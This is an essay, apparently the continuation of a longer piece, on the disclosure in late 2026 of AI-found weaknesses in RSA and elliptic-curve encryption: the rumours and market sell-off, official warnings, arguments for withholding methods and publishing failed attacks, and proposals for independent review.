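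Also on 29 November, Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, posted a link to CIRG's new website. People took it as a sign of a coming announcement, and he had to explain that it wasn't. By then a rumour was circulating that an AI company had cracked the encryption behind online banking. Elon Musk had helped to spread it, according to *‘This isn’t over’* (Nolan, 2026).

None of these people gave away the method, but hints and leaks both become more likely as more people know a result. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Flerov inferred secret fission research from missing journal articles alone, and the public in November had much more evidence than that.

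Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had a copy of the draft, posted before publication that he did not think it affected Bitcoin or Ethereum as people use them today. Constantin (2026) reported in *Kobeissi says Anthropic’s cryptography result is ‘very significant’* that a government source had told *New Scientist* the work was theoretical, and that Yael Tauman Kalai of MIT had said it would not threaten today's encryption. On 1 December Kobeissi asked why Anthropic had left the reassurance to "random folks like me" and allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle".

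The mathematician Elliot Glazer went further, writing that the main paper had never needed responsible disclosure and that everyone who kept it secret had caused unnecessary panic. This overstates the case, because the delay would have been welcome if the reviewers had found a practical use for the attack.

thezvi's reply to the critics is that they also assumed nothing more serious was going on. Within two days the NSA had shown that assumption to be wrong.

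### A market falls on three sentences

The second round went worse because this time the withheld findings concerned systems in use. Late on 2 December, eight technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, urged everyone to move to post-quantum encryption "as soon as possible". Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare, which carries much of the web's traffic, then wrote on X that his company had been briefed, that it was "a big deal" and that he could not give all the details.

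When a reader asked what was affected, Prince answered, "Assume anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography." Another asked whether someone had cracked the common form of RSA. Prince replied that there were worse things, and later deleted the reply. A few hours later, he told people that they were not doomed and had time.

Bitcoin relies on elliptic-curve cryptography to prove ownership. Its price fell from about $59,300 to about $50,900, or 14 per cent, and the whole cryptocurrency market lost roughly $200 billion in a day, according to Torpey (2026), in *Cloudflare CEO Sparks Massive Crypto Sell-Off With Encryption Warning*. Prince's posts were only part of the cause. Traders were also reading the official warnings, and coins had just been moved from four wallets untouched since about 2010. Forced sales by people who had borrowed to invest probably deepened the fall.

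Official statements were also unclear about timing. The NSA called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat", while the joint statement from the three agencies denied an immediate and widespread one. *'Do not ignore this'*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, lists these among "conflicting statements" from officials. The two statements are compatible, because a threat can be absent today and serious in five years. But readers who did not know which algorithms were in question could not tell whether the threat was immediate or five years away.

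False claims were hard to answer for the same reason. On 4 December the former hedge fund manager Martin Shkreli joked that somebody had proved ordinary computers could efficiently do anything quantum computers can, a result that would be disastrous for RSA encryption. OpenAI's Chen had to deny it flatly.

The statements of 5 December were better. The companies and the government released them together, the companies said plainly what was not affected, and a US official told Axios that nobody's bank account was being drained and people did not need to hoard food. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes this as an attempt to avoid repeating the chaotic warnings earlier in the week. Almost everything in the joint statement would have been just as safe to publish on 2 December.

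### Whether to withhold the method

The case for withholding these methods is stronger than for most dangerous results, because most defenders need little more than a warning. In coordinated disclosure, a software company needs the details of a flaw to write the fix. Here the fix, post-quantum encryption, already exists, and a bank can install it without knowing what is wrong with the old kind.

Replacing encryption takes years. President Trump's order of June 2026 gave federal agencies until 2030 to replace the way their most important systems exchange keys, until 2031 to replace digital signatures, and until 2035 to finish. The 90 days that software companies used to get to fix a flaw would be far too short. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027, and Cloudflare has moved its date from 2029 to 2027. But equipment such as satellites and industrial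 controllers may keep the old encryption for its whole working life.

The NSA also warns that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later. The mathematician Michele Mosca has a simple rule for this problem. Let x be the number of years that data must stay secret, y the years until its owner finishes changing the encryption, and z the years until an adversary has a working attack. Some data will be exposed if:

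x + y > z

A hospital that must keep records secret for ten years and takes five years to move to new encryption is exposed if an attack arrives within fifteen years. Migrating faster shortens that period but doesn't protect messages that somebody has already recorded. Those stay secret only while adversaries lack the attack, so each year of withholding it has some value, even after the public knows that the weakness exists.

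It is uncertain how many years that will be. GCHQ and IBM kept their discoveries secret for between four and sixteen years, but they were hiding them from people who worked by hand. In 2026 two companies found weaknesses within months of each other. Shortly before October, two teams had also separately found a pair of critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by much of the web. Theft could end the secrecy even sooner. In CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology says AI companies now need to secure their models like national security assets.

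Chen's reported instruction makes sense if OpenAI is worried about staff accidentally finding a dangerous result and sharing it. It would be a bad general policy, because a weakness remains when honest researchers stop looking for it. The companies make the same point in their joint statement, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not keep adversaries from similar discoveries. They also say they are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. These safeguards should hinder outside criminals, but they will also hinder outside cryptographers whom the companies have not approved for access.

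Withholding the method puts people who design new systems at a disadvantage, because they need to know which mathematical ideas to avoid and a general warning about old encryption doesn't tell them. The Japanese cipher of the 1980s failed because its designers lacked this kind of knowledge. The companies could reduce the problem by briefing the people who write standards, both in the United States and in other countries.

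### Publishing the attacks that failed

In its assessment of the lattice papers, CIRG asked AI companies to share what they had tried, which systems they had failed to break, and how much effort they had spent on each. People trust a cipher because many capable attackers have failed to break it. If companies announce only their successes, the public doesn't learn which systems withstood their attacks.

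Suppose experts think there is a 20 per cent chance that a system has a weakness, and that a strong model would find such a weakness 60 per cent of the time. If the model tries and fails, the chance that the system is weak falls to:

(0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8) ≈ 9 per cent

A second, independent failure would lower the probability of a weakness to about 4 per cent. The report has to include how much effort the model spent, because a model that worked on the problem for an hour might have had only a one-in-twenty chance of finding the weakness, and its failure would be almost no evidence against one. Anthropic did some of this in November, when it reported finding no better attack by ordinary computers on any of the main lattice systems.

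Regular reports could reveal results a company meant to withhold. If it normally lists every system that survived its tests, and then leaves out one it is known to have tested, readers can guess why. Valsorda drew a similar conclusion from what the NSA told people to remove. To make this harder, a company could publish its results once a year, after a delay, and never give a full list of what it tested. The reports would be less useful, but still much better than the present practice of announcing only successes.

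### Who holds the knowledge and who reviews it

In 1981, knowledge of cryptography was spread among academics who needed little more than paper and time. Any of them could publish, and so could their colleagues in Israel or Switzerland. The NSA had the experts and secret information needed to judge a paper, but no power to stop its publication. In 2026, the December findings came from a few companies with models that nobody else can use, which makes withholding findings much easier for now. That may change, since the companies themselves point out that other countries have laboratories too.

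The government's interest has changed too. Most of the research that worried Inman would have made the public's messages harder for others to read, including the NSA. The 2026 findings make messages easier to read, and the NSA is urging Americans to replace the weak systems, so this time its advice seems to serve the public's interest.

An agency that learns of a weakness before the public does can use it against foreign systems in the meantime. The companies say they reported their findings promptly, but they will not give dates, so outsiders cannot tell how long the NSA knew before it issued a warning. Their statement mentions consulting only the US government, although people everywhere use the same encryption. The consultation was voluntary, as in 1981, but a company whose best models the government had forced offline in June may not have felt very free to ignore the government's advice.

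The Study Group at least proposed a committee, with most members from outside the NSA, for authors who disagreed with the agency. Nobody has announced a similar committee for the December findings. CIRG assessed the lattice papers, which are now public and were harmless in practice, but has published no assessment of the withheld weaknesses, which matter more. A panel of cryptographers from several countries could examine the withheld work in confidence and tell the public only how serious it is and how long the migration can safely take. The panel should also be able to say whether the companies and the NSA are withholding more than they need to. It should probably have about five members, instead of CIRG's 21, to limit the risk of hints about the weaknesses getting out.
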